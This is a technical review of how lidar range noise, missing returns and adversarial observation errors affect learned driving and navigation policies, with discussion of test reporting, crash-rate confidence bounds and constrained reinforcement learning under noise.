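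Brief gaps in detection can also be dangerous, even when there are few of them. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, corrupted the live lidar data of a full-size Volkswagen as it drove past parked cars at 20 km/h. The car detects objects, then plans a path around them. Randomly thinning the points lost about a quarter of the detections in recorded data, yet the car completed the route. Uniform noise lost under 6% of them, but the car crashed in one run after a tenth of the route. Counting errors in recorded scans would therefore have ranked the two corruptions in the wrong order. Before the crash, parked cars had briefly vanished and reappeared between frames, and the researchers suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path.

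### Needless braking and hidden obstacles

Readings that are too short make obstacles appear where there are none, so the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily. Readings that are too long, including most missing returns, can hide a real obstacle. A test that counts only collisions may show little effect from short readings because a car that stops often rarely hits anything.

*Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) tested short readings in a simulated overtaking task for small racing cars. All the noisy runs had jitter of 5 cm, a delay of 200 ms and a 30% chance that the previous scan would replace the new one. The researchers also set 12% of the beams in a 40° forward cone to read 10 cm in 0%, 20% or 40% of scans. One controller checks candidate paths against the scan and rejects those that seem blocked. As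 the false readings became more frequent, it failed mainly by running out of time or getting too close to the other car.

The second controller uses a learned network to blend two simpler controllers, and its rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel think this is partly because the network receives a summary of the forward distances, such as their minimum or a low percentile, instead of checking every beam. That explanation seems incomplete, because if 12% of the forward beams read 10 cm, both the minimum and the 10th percentile would be 10 cm. The second controller also smooths its blending over time, and one of the simpler controllers follows a stored racing line without using the lidar. The experiment did not separate these effects.

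Jitter alone can cause needless braking. In *Don't Risk It!*, Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot that crosses a crowded lobby using only lidar. They added independent noise of σ = 5 cm to the measured distances. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 90 seconds without a collision. The table gives their results with 35 pedestrians, from 100 clean runs and 50 noisy runs per planner.

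| Planner | Success, clean | Success, noisy | Average time, clean | Average time, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA (tries out short motions) | 79% | 38% | 13.5 s | 31.8 s |
| TEB (bends a planned path) | 71% | 30% | 12.3 s | 40.2 s |
| SCOPE (predicts occupied space) | 80% | 66% | 14.8 s | 26.3 s |
| DRIP (learns the clearance of each path) | 87% | 82% | 12.1 s | 12.9 s |

The noise made DWA brake repeatedly, and TEB's average path grew from 5.5 m to 18.1 m. Pulicken and colleagues attribute DRIP's steadiness to its uncertainty estimates, which rise with noise and steer the robot towards less crowded paths. DRIP's training data may also help, because more than half the samples came from real robots with real sensor noise. With only 50 noisy runs, DRIP's fall from 87% to 82% could easily be due to chance, but the falls for DWA and TEB are far too large to be explained that way.

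Missing returns seem to be more dangerous than noise for a policy that steers directly from a scan. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a 21-beam policy from Ivanov and colleagues in a simulated hallway 1.5 m wide. The researchers either removed three or five beams or added noise drawn uniformly from zero to either 0.9 m or 1 m. They report that crashes were less common with noise than with missing beams, but they give no crash rates and left out runs shorter than 25 steps. The noise could only lengthen readings, by about half a metre on average. If the policy steers by comparing left with right, most of this error would cancel, but the error from a few missing beams on one side would not.

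### A parking policy that often stays still

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a learned policy that parks a simulated Audi (*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*). Five times a second, the policy sets the throttle, brake, steering and reverse based on its last five observations, each of which contains readings from 61 lidar beams and some vehicle signals. With clean scans, it parks successfully in about 96% of attempts.

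The researchers took one moment from each of three successful attempts. In the first, the car is entering a space between two other cars. In the second, a vehicle is behind it, and in the third, two are on its left. For each moment, they defined two sets of dangerous commands, such as at least 90% throttle with a hard left turn and no brake. They used Marabou, a program that searches for inputs that make a network produce a given output, to check whether the policy would issue such a command, and found that it never did with clean scans.

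They repeated the check 1,000 times at each noise level with two types of noise. Gaussian noise changed every beam, with standard deviations from low values to above 1. The inputs run from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.6 is 30% of the full range, or 6 m for a lidar that measures up to 20 m, which is far more than real jitter. "Pixel" noise replaced a fraction of the beams with arbitrary values inside the normal range, which is closer to the effect of a failed beam or a raindrop.

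The policy became slightly less safe at low and medium noise levels. In the worst example reported, Gaussian noise led to a dangerous command in 11% of trials. In most cases, the car then stayed still more often and issued fewer dangerous commands beyond a Gaussian level of about 0.6, or with 20% to 40% of the beams replaced. With pixel noise, the share of trials in which it stayed still levelled off at around half.

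Bellotti and colleagues suggest that heavy collision penalties during training taught the policy to move only when it was safe, and that a stationary car could ask the driver to take over. A policy in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) behaved similarly. After training without noise, it often let the time run out when its lidar readings were noisy, while policies trained with noise took more risks. In both studies the noisy inputs lay outside the range the policy had seen in training. Staying still may therefore be an accident of how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs, and another network could just as well accelerate. Stopping is also safe only in places like car parks, because a car stopped on a motorway is a hazard.

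The parking result concerns single decisions, not whole drives. Each check used one fixed noisy input, for which the network has only one output, so running the network would have given the same answer. The 11% also does not translate directly into a crash rate. If decisions were independent, there would be a 69% chance of at least one dangerous command in ten decisions, or two seconds of driving. But a car that accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² for one decision, a fifth of a second, moves only 6 cm. Several dangerous commands in a row are a greater danger, and such commands may well cluster because each noisy scan stays in the stack for five decisions.

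### How quickly safety falls as noise rises

Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend that researchers plot performance against noise and delay, because a racing car near the limit of its tyres may drive well until noise or delay reaches some level, then suddenly lose control. They illustrate this sudden failure with a sketch rather than measured data. Few researchers seem to have published measured curves for policies that steer from a whole scan. The clearest recent examples come from systems that receive the positions of other vehicles.

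*REINS* (2026) compares two trajectory planners on a simulated highway, with Gaussian noise set as a percentage of each input's normal standard deviation. For the REINS planner, the collision rate rises from 5.67% without noise to 5.92%, 6.51% and 8.14% at noise levels of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. For Plan-R1, the strongest competing planner, it rises from 12.83% to 13.71%, 15.42% and 19.87%. For both planners, each doubling of the noise roughly triples the increase over the noise-free rate, so a straight line through the results at 0% and 2.5% noise would underestimate the collision rate at higher levels.

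*CoPark* (2026) found a similar gradual decline in a parking policy trained on exact observations and then given noisy positions and headings for other cars. The policy's success rate of 84.7% fell by 1.2, 3.5 and 9.1 percentage points at low, medium and high noise, and collisions with other vehicles rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. None of these curves drops suddenly within the range tested, but a detector had, in effect, already turned the scan into a short list of vehicles. Missing returns in a raw scan might produce a much sharper drop.

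## How noise levels are chosen and reported in closed-loop tests

A noise level of σ = 0.01 can mean one centimetre in one study and half a metre in another, depending on the unit. Even when the unit is given, σ does not specify which inputs receive the noise, what happens at the sensor's limits or how long an error lasts. Two tests with the same σ can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

### Converting σ to metres

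Networks usually train better when their inputs have similar sizes, so researchers rescale distances before the network receives them. If they map a lidar's maximum range R linearly onto an interval of width w, then noise of σ on the rescaled values corresponds to

σ in metres = σR/w

Keswani and Bhattacharyya map distances of up to 50 m to values between 0 and 1, so R = 50 m and w = 1. They plot reward and cost against σ, and examine the policies' actions at σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, which they describe as 1% and 10% of the range. These levels equal 0.5 m and 5 m. The data sheet of Hesai's road lidar gives a jitter of 3 cm, or 0.0006 on this scale, so the two noise levels are about 17 and 167 times that jitter.

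Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a different scale in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*. They trained a neural ODE, a network that computes how fast its output changes, to overtake a slower car in simulation. The network receives 100 lidar distances of up to 20 m, each divided by 200, so the entries run from 0 to 0.1. Noise with σ = 0.01 on those entries would have a standard deviation of 2 m in distance.

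To find where a policy fails, a test has to use noise larger than the sensor's normal jitter, and a σ of 5 m may reveal that point. But noise that large is a poor model of bad weather. Keswani and Bhattacharyya motivate their test with rain and fog, but they acknowledge that they used only Gaussian noise and that more realistic sensor errors remain to be tested. A missing return, for example, changes one reading by metres and leaves the others accurate.

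Some researchers set the noise as a fraction of the input. *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) simulates a robot driving around an obstacle and, in each test, adds uniform noise of 10% of the input's magnitude. The inputs are the robot's state and its goal, not lidar distances. If the rule applies to each number separately, a position coordinate of 20 m receives up to 2 m of noise and a coordinate of 1 m receives up to 10 cm. Moving the origin of the map would then change the noise, even if the robot and obstacle stayed where they were. The rule would make more sense for lidar distances, which have a natural zero, but a reading of 50 m would still receive up to 5 m of noise.

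### Clipping, distribution and timing

Adding Gaussian noise to a distance can produce a value that no sensor would report. With σ = 5 m and an obstacle 2 m away, 34% of the readings would be negative. Clipping them at zero gives the policy the same input as an obstacle touching the sensor. A beam that meets nothing within 50 m is entered as exactly 1, and noise raises half of such entries above 1, to values that the policy never received in training. Clipping resets those entries to 1 but leaves the others too short, which lowers the average reading for these beams by 2 m. A real lidar produces neither error, because a missing return has no measured distance for jitter to change.

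The same number can also describe different amounts of noise. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests trained policies on simulated robots without looking inside the networks. It adds Gaussian or uniform noise at levels of 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and adversarial noise, which is chosen to cause failures, at 0, 0.03 and 0.06. Each level is a fraction of an input's full range. By the usual convention, 0.1 would be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise but the maximum size of the uniform noise. The uniform noise would then have a standard deviation of only 0.058, and none of its errors would exceed 0.1, compared with 32% of the Gaussian errors. Scaling by the range also requires every input to have a range. Speed has no obvious upper limit, so someone has to choose one before 5% of its range is defined.

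How often the errors change also matters, because a car averages out errors better when they change more often. Delay adds an error that σ does not include. At 5 m/s, a car travels 1 m during the 200 ms delay in Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's test, which is 20 times the standard deviation of their jitter.

### Settings in five studies

The table lists the settings for one group of tests in each study. A dash means the researchers did not give that setting in their description of the test.

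| Study | Noise | Inputs that receive it | Clipping | Correlation | Noise in training | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | Gaussian; σ as a fraction of 50 m, including 0.01 and 0.1 | Lidar distances | – | – | – | 500 |
| Xiao and colleagues, neural ODE | "Noisy lidar", with no distribution or level | 100 lidar distances | – | – | – | 100 |
| Xiao and colleagues, *ABNet* | Uniform; 10% of input magnitude | Robot's state and goal; no lidar | – | – | None mentioned | 100 |
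| Elgouhary and El-Wakeel | Gaussian, σ = 5 cm; also delay, repeated scans and false 10 cm readings | Lidar scan | At sensor limits | Repeated scans keep their errors; jitter not specified | None; added at evaluation | 30 |
| GS and colleagues | Gaussian, uniform or adversarial; fraction of each input's range | Observations and actions | – | Independent between runs; within a run not specified | None mentioned | 10,000 |

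None of these studies links its noise level to measurements from a particular lidar. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel come closest to a complete description of the noise. Their noise level of 5 cm is plausible for a small scanner, though it is above the 3 cm limit on the UST-10LX's data sheet.

The neural ODE test is the hardest to repeat. Xiao and colleagues give the speeds (18 m/s for the controlled car and 13.5 m/s for the other), but they don't give a noise level in the main description or the appendix, so a reader can't tell whether the controller was reported safe with scan errors of centimetres or metres. The training data also came from a simulator they had not released.

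The column on inputs does not show all the differences. Besides the scan, the neural ODE receives the states of both cars, which Xiao and colleagues assume come from other sensors, such as GPS, or from communication between the cars. When only the lidar is noisy, the network still has another source for the same information, so a policy that has only the scan would face a harder test at the same σ.

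Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe the noise in one place as applied to the lidar input and in another as injected into the observation, so it is unclear whether the 12 numbers that mark the edge of the road were also noisy. For some of the policies, a second network uses the observation to predict how soon an unsafe event will occur, and the policy receives that prediction as well. A reader would need to know whether the second network also received the noisy scan.

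In the racing test, a learned network blends two controllers, one of which steers from the lidar scan. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel explain that a separate program corrupts the scan before it reaches this controller. However, their list of software connections shows the controller receiving the original scan, and the corrupted scan only as an optional input to the blending network. They may have redirected the controller's connection for the noisy runs, but if not, it was steering from clean scans.

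### What simulators add by default

A study that mentions no noise may still include some, because simulators have different defaults. According to MetaDrive's *Configuration* page, every environment uses default settings except where users override them. The default lidar returns exact distances, with no Gaussian noise and no dropped readings. Unless Keswani and Bhattacharyya changed these settings, their policies learned from clean scans.

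F1TENTH Gym, a simulator for small racing cars, adds white noise to its laser scans. Its *Laser Scan Simulator Models* page lists a default standard deviation of 0.01, which is 1 cm because the simulator's distances are in metres. This is a third of the UST-10LX's data-sheet limit but two to three times the scatter that Xu and Schwertfeger measured on a metal door. The setting does not add bias or missing returns.

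Elgouhary and El-Wakeel used F1TENTH Gym, and if they kept its default noise setting, their runs without added errors already had 1 cm of jitter and their noisy runs had √(5² + 1²) = 5.1 cm instead of 5 cm. The difference is negligible here, but a researcher who adds noise with σ = 1 cm on top of the default would be comparing 1 cm of noise with 1.4 cm.

The *Sensors reference* for CARLA, an open-source simulator of full-size cars in towns, lists zero default noise for the simulated accelerometer and gyroscope. In CARLA's 0.9 releases, the lidar's range noise is also zero by default, but the lidar drops 45% of its points at random and some additional points with weak echoes. A user who keeps the defaults therefore gets exact distances with almost half of the points missing. The output omits these points, so a policy that needs a fixed-length list of distances needs a rule for filling the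 gaps. Filling them with the maximum distance would scatter apparent openings across every wall, while copying a neighbouring beam's distance would hide most of the gaps.

The random seed for the noise in CARLA's motion sensors also has a default, which is 0, and a fixed seed can reproduce the same sequence of errors in every run. This helps when comparing two policies, because both face the same errors. But if the start, the traffic and the noise are all the same, and nothing else is random, a hundred runs contain no more information than one.

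### What zero collisions can show

Suppose a car crashes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of N runs without a crash is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a policy completes 100 runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is 2.95%. A policy that crashes at that rate would still have a 5% chance of completing all 100 runs safely. Zero collisions in 100 runs therefore rules out a crash rate of 10% at this confidence level, but not one of 2%.

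GS and colleagues use a more general formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests with crashes. If k of N runs fail, the upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. With k = 0, this gives the formula above. The table shows the 95% confidence bound for the number of runs in each of the five studies.

| Runs | Upper bound with no crashes | Upper bound with one crash |
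|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

Even the smaller bounds can be weak for driving, because the runs are short. The Waymo scenarios that Keswani and Bhattacharyya sampled for training have an average track length of 130 m. If a policy drove 500 such scenarios without a crash, the bound of 0.6% per scenario would still allow about one crash every 22 km.

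Testing several noise levels requires more runs at each level. GS and colleagues accept a policy at a given setting if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, with 90% confidence. For a single setting, 45 runs without a failure would be enough. But they test nine settings, combining three levels of observation noise with three levels of action noise, and each setting's bound has its own chance of being wrong. They therefore divide the permitted 10% chance of error by nine, which raises the requirement to 88 failure-free runs per setting. Their 10,000 runs far exceed that minimum, so they can also certify policies that sometimes fail.

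A small difference in crash counts is also weak evidence that noise makes a policy worse. Suppose there are no crashes in 100 clean runs and three in 100 noisy runs. If noise had no effect, there would still be a 12% chance that all three crashes fell among the noisy runs. With five crashes, that chance drops to 3%. Researchers can get more evidence from the same number of runs by using identical starts and traffic with and without noise, then counting the starts at which only the noisy run crashed.

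Repeated runs of one trained network don't show how much results vary between training seeds. GS and colleagues trained one policy per method and task, with a single random seed. Their 10,000 runs give a precise failure rate for that policy, but another seed might produce one that reacts differently to noise. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained with four seeds, which gives some information about this variation if they report results for each seed separately.

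GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the robot does not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. A robot that stands still therefore fails any test that requires it to reach a goal. But a run with a cost of 90 can pass, so zero reported failures does not mean there were no unsafe events.

### How a mean curve can hide rare crashes

Keswani and Bhattacharyya's noise curves show only average reward and average cost, so readers can't tell how many drives were unsafe. For one of their policies, the average cost over 1,000 clean scenarios was 2.00, with a standard deviation of 6.38.

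The standard deviation gives a lower limit on the share of unsafe scenarios. If X is the cost of a scenario, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies

P(X > 0) ≥ (mean of X)² / (mean of X²)

The mean of X² is 6.38² + 2.00² = 44.7, so the mean and standard deviation alone put the share of scenarios with an unsafe event between 4/44.7, or 9%, and 100%. The researchers also report that this policy left the road in 16% of scenarios with clean scans, which narrows the range. They give no standard deviations or event rates for their noise curves, so readers can't do the same calculation for noisy scans.

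The curves also have sampling error. With a standard deviation of 6.38, an average over 500 scenarios has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.56. Noise may widen this margin by increasing the spread, especially if it causes very many unsafe steps in a few drives. But a crash with a cost of 2 that occurs in one drive out of 200 raises the average by only 0.01, which would be invisible on the plot.

*ABNet* reports the lowest safety margin across its 100 runs, along with an average. The lowest value reveals even a single bad run, but it tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it would be unfair to compare the worst of 100 runs with the worst of 10,000. The margin is in square metres, not metres, because it is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius of a forbidden circle. If the radius is 5 m, a margin of 2 square metres means that the robot stayed only about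 20 cm outside the circle.

Safety outcomes should come from the simulator's true state. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel count a run as unsafe if the forward clearance stays below 35 cm for three control steps in a row (0.1 seconds). According to their list of connections, the program that records the results reads the original scan. If it read the corrupted scan instead, and received a new one at every control step, false 10 cm readings in 40% of scans would trigger this rule after 0.8 seconds on average, however well the car drove.

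### What a comparable test should report

Maghsoumi and Fallah propose reporting rules for autonomous racing. They ask researchers to describe:

- the computer, memory, sensors and limits of the steering and motors
- how many times a second perception, planning and control each run
- the software that passes messages between components, and how it synchronises them
- how much of the available computing power the system uses, and how long its calculations take

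For timing, they want histograms or high percentiles, such as the 95th and 99th, because a rare slow calculation can destabilise a car whose controller is fast enough on average. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's blending controller, for example, took 32 ms per step on average, just within its 33 ms control period, but its slowest step took 47 ms.

Maghsoumi and Fallah also recommend stress tests with added sensing delay, noise in the car's estimated position, slower control, altered friction and partial loss of sensor data. They advise researchers to compare several controllers both in simulation and on real hardware, since the best one in simulation may not be the best on the track. These rules would make the timing of a test much clearer. They do not specify how to describe the noise itself or how many runs to make, and the studies above differ most on exactly those points. For tests of policies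 that steer from lidar, a report should also include:

- the noise distribution and its level in metres, together with the sensor's maximum range and any rescaling
- the treatment of readings outside the sensor's limits and of missing returns
- how errors are correlated between beams and between scans, the number of scans per second, and any delay
- every input and component that receives the noisy data, including any safety filter
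- the noise used in training, the simulator's version and any defaults that the researchers changed
- the number of trained networks, the number of independent runs for each, and the random seeds
- the numbers of collisions, road departures and unfinished runs, with and without noise, from the same starts

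## Average-cost limits learned from clean scans

If constrained reinforcement learning uses exact distances, the resulting policy is only known to keep its average cost below the limit for a car with a perfect lidar. Range noise can push the average cost over the limit even if the network, roads and traffic stay the same.

### What the limit applies to

The training problem is

maximise J^R(π) subject to J^C(π) ≤ κ

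J^R(π) is the expected reward of a drive and J^C(π), as before, its expected cost. Each further step discounts both by another factor γ, slightly below 1. The expectations average over starting positions, traffic and the policy's own random choices, since a policy in training usually outputs a probability for each action. With clean scans, the probability of action u in state x is π(u | g(x)). With errors that are independent from one scan to the next, it becomes

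π_noisy(u | x) = E[π(u | g(x) + e)]

A noisy lidar therefore has the same effect as changing the policy. Training limits J^C(π), but the car's actual cost is J^C(π_noisy), and nothing in the training problem connects the two.

Suppose a policy passes parked cars with a gap of exactly 30 cm when its scans are clean. It never touches one, so its cost is zero. If noise makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of 15 cm, the car hits 2.3% of the parked cars. With ten parked cars on each route and a cost of 2 per collision, the average cost is 0.46, which would exceed a limit of 0.1.

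Many algorithms enforce the limit κ with a multiplier λ, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. They train the policy to maximise J^R − λ(J^C − κ) and raise λ whenever the measured cost exceeds κ. The algorithms stop using λ after training, so nothing corrects the policy if noise later raises the cost.

The best policy under the limit may also leave no margin for noise. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that this policy's average cost is exactly κ whenever some riskier policy would earn more reward. Suppose κ is 0.2, a careful policy costs 0.1, and a riskier one earns more but costs 1.1. Choosing the riskier policy at random for one drive in ten brings the average cost to exactly 0.2 and earns more than always being careful. The proof assumes that the policy can make this kind of random choice.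 Trained networks often end up below the limit, but the training objective doesn't reward them for staying there.

### Five algorithms and a violation predictor

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested five constrained algorithms on recorded traffic. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each update to changes that it estimates will keep the cost within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-PID adjust the multiplier λ, and TRPO-PID uses a feedback controller to do so. OnCRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost, and P3O adds a penalty for excess cost to its objective.

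Each algorithm trained policies on 5,000 Waymo scenarios or 5,000 from the Boston part of nuPlan, another collection of recorded drives. In MetaDrive's replays, the other vehicles reacted to the learning car. The policy earned reward for progress along the route and lost some for pointing the wrong way or straying from the middle of the lane. As before, each step in which the car collided or was off the road had a cost of 2.

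They also trained a version of each algorithm with an added network that predicts how soon the next violation will occur. This method, Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), comes from *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025). After each training drive, a program labels each step with the number of steps until the next violation, capped at 60. It groups these numbers in pairs to make 30 categories, the last of which includes steps with no violation ahead. The network learns to output a probability for each category, and the policy receives these 30 probabilities alongside its usual observation.

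Mani and colleagues designed SRPL to make learning faster and safer, because early penalties can make a policy explore too little. On their own MetaDrive task, SRPL raised CPO's success rate from 9% to 47%. Results on recorded traffic were more mixed. The table shows average results without and with SRPL over 1,000 test scenarios with clean scans.

| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo scenarios completed | Waymo scenarios with a road departure | nuPlan cost |
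|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 16% → 21% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 20% → 14% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 36% → 12% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 22% → 21% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 12% → 9% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

On Waymo, adding SRPL to CPO lowered its average cost by a quarter, but the car left the road in more scenarios. The car presumably spent fewer steps off the road each time, or collided less. On nuPlan, adding SRPL more than doubled the cost of both TRPO-PID and OnCRPO.

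A controller can also exceed its average-cost limit when it drives on roads unlike those it was trained on, even with clean scans. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID without SRPL had a cost of 2.49 when trained on nuPlan and 9.70 when trained on Waymo.

### What happened when the scans were noisy

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested each Waymo-trained policy on 500 Waymo scenarios per noise level. CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise. A cost of 10 is equivalent to five steps per drive with a collision or a road departure. CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. The other policies with SRPL also kept costs low as noise increased, while costs rose for those without it. These figures come from the version of the paper that Keswani and Bhattacharyya posted on 23 December 2025, four days after the first.

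At low and moderate noise, the SRPL versions also earned more reward, so they can't have kept their costs low simply by standing still. At high noise, their performance fell too, and a low cost could mean that the car was barely moving, as with the parking policy that often stayed still when its inputs were very noisy.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the predictions steady the policy's actions. They compared the actions CPO and SRPL-CPO chose on clean and noisy scans, using 100 observations from different scenarios. SRPL reduced the variance by 3.5 percentage points at σ = 0.01 (half a metre) and by 79.7 points at σ = 0.1.

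If CPO's cost had already jumped near σ = 0.01, a difference of 3.5 points would hardly explain it. The measure also mixes variation caused by noise with variation between scenarios, which call for different actions even with perfect scans. A policy that braked in every scene would have no variance. A better test would measure how far noise moves the action in each scene and whether that change makes the action more dangerous.

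### Why a predictor with the same noisy scan might help

In the published design, the predictor S receives the same observation o as the policy, so the action π(o, S(o)) depends only on o. The predictor adds no new information about the road, and a large enough network could in principle learn the same mapping without it. If the predictor had received the clean scan during the noise test, its steadying effect would be easy to explain, but the car would have had information that no real lidar provides.

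With the same noisy scan as input, the sensitivity of the combined policy is

J = ∂π/∂o + (∂π/∂S)(∂S/∂o)

The second term can partly cancel the first or add to it. SRPL makes the actions steadier only if the trained policy relies less on the raw distances and the predictor responds weakly to noise.

The predictor might respond weakly to noise because it turns internal scores into probabilities, which change little when one outcome scores far above the others. With two outcomes whose scores differ by 5, the leading one has a probability of 99.3%. If noise cuts the difference to 4, the probability falls only to 98.2%. But when the scores are equal, the same change of 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%. Noise would therefore change the prediction little on a clear road, but much more when a collision is about as likely as not.

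Noise might also make the predictor pessimistic. With σ = 5 m and obstacles 20 m away in every direction, the shortest of 120 readings is typically about 7 m. The predictor might then forecast an early violation in almost every scan, and the policy might slow down each time. This would give steady actions and few collisions, but less progress.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the policy a noisy scan and the predictor a clean one, then swapping the scans. They could also replace the predictions with fixed numbers. If the actions still stayed steady, the benefit would come from how SRPL changed the policy during training, not from its predictions while driving.

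Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that the predictor also adds an average delay of 52 milliseconds, which they call minimal. A car at 15 m/s travels 78 cm in that time. MetaDrive waits for each action before it advances the simulation, so the test would not normally include this delay.

The Gaussian test also doesn't show how the predictor performs when returns are missing. A predictor trained on clean scans could be confidently wrong about a dark car that returned no light.

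### Did any policy meet its limit?

Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not state the value of κ, so readers can't tell whether any policy met its limit, with or without noise. Mani and colleagues used a limit of 1 in their MetaDrive task, where each collision had a cost of 1. If κ were also 1 here, all ten policies in the table would exceed it with clean scans on both datasets.

But an unsafe step costs twice as much in the newer study, so the equivalent limit is 2. Eight of the ten policies would meet that limit on Waymo, and four would meet it on nuPlan. Many default settings in OmniSafe, the software library used for training, use a limit of 25. CPO would meet that limit even after noise raised its cost to 10. The comparison is approximate because the formal limit applies to discounted cost, while the tables give each drive's total cost.

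The noise test therefore shows a large rise in CPO's cost, but it does not show that a guarantee was broken. Replaying the recorded human drives gave an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo, far below that of any trained policy.

### Worst-case observation errors

Worst-case theory replaces the probability distribution for e with a set of permitted errors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines one version, called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state x, an imaginary adversary picks an observation ν(x) from a permitted set B(x). The policy chooses an action based on ν(x), but the next state depends on that action and the true state x. For a lidar, B(x) could contain every scan whose readings are all within 10 cm of the true distances.

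The adversary knows the policy and picks the error that does the most harm, whereas in ordinary partial observability errors have fixed probabilities. The main results assume that the adversary always picks the same error in the same state. This assumption fits a mirror that always causes the same false lidar reading in the same place, but not a bias that drifts as the sensor warms up.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a repeated calculation converges to a fixed policy's expected reward under the worst permitted errors. Finding the best policy is harder. In their three-state example, the adversary can make each state look like one that needs a different action, so the policy that is best with clean observations earns nothing, while one that acts at random still earns something. They also prove that sometimes no policy that acts on the current observation alone is best in every state.

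They bound the loss of expected reward by αD. D is the largest change that a permitted error can make to the probability of any set of actions, and

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 R_max. But the total discounted reward can't fall by more than 200 R_max whatever happens, so the bound is useful only if errors change the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

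Random errors can do much less harm than deliberately chosen errors of the same maximum size. In a simulation where a one-legged robot learns to hop, an ordinary policy's average reward fell from 3,168 to 2,915 with random errors and to 734 with chosen ones. A Gaussian noise test may therefore be a poor guide to the worst case.

### A stated limit broken by noise

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to cost limits. They trained simulated robots with PPO-Lagrangian and a cost limit of 5. In the "run" tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast but has to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In the "circle" tasks, it moves around a circle that is partly outside the permitted region. These robots do not use lidar to steer, so ε, the largest change to any input, cannot be converted to metres. The table shows the average cost per episode over five training seeds, with 50 episodes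 per seed.

| Task | ε | Clean | Random errors | Errors chosen to raise cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.05 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 |
| Drone, run | 0.025 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 |
| Ant, run | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 |
| Car, circle | 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| Drone, circle | 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| Ant, circle | 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 |

With clean observations, all six average costs were below the limit of 5. Random errors pushed four of them over the limit, and chosen errors pushed all six over. The car in the run task had an average cost well below the cost limit, but it probably drove just below the speed limit, where a small error is enough to cause a violation.

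Random errors lowered its reward by only 1.5%, from 561 to 553, while the cost rose a hundredfold, so the reward was almost no help in detecting the danger. Errors chosen to raise the reward were often as dangerous as those chosen to raise the cost, because they made the robots take risks that earned more reward. Errors chosen to lower the reward left costs below the limit in the four tasks tested. A search for the noise that most harms driving performance could therefore miss the noise that causes crashes.

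Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the cost under worst-case errors:

J^C(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_max·[1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²]·[p + γ/(1 − γ)]

Here π∘ν is the policy acting on the adversary's observations, C_max is the largest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. L limits how quickly the action probabilities can change with the observation, so Lε is the most that a permitted error can change them.

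The formula correctly gives κ when ε is zero, but the bound grows quickly with ε. With the paper's γ of 0.995, κ = 5, C_max = 1 and p = 1, Lε = 0.001 gives a bound of about 149, while the maximum possible discounted cost is 200. An ε large enough to cover missing returns would allow every possible scan. A more useful set of allowed scans would let a few beams take any value while the rest stay close to their true values.

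### Putting the errors into the constraint

To include errors in the limit, Liu and colleagues change the training problem to

maximise J^R(π∘ν) subject to J^C(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every permitted ν

In practice, the method trains the policy against observation errors chosen to raise either its cost or its reward. In the run task, training against cost-raising errors cut the car's cost under those errors from 184 to almost zero, but lowered its reward with clean observations by 10%. In the circle task, that reward fell by 40%. The constraint covers every permitted error only if the search finds the worst one, which it may miss because it follows gradients through learned estimates of cost.

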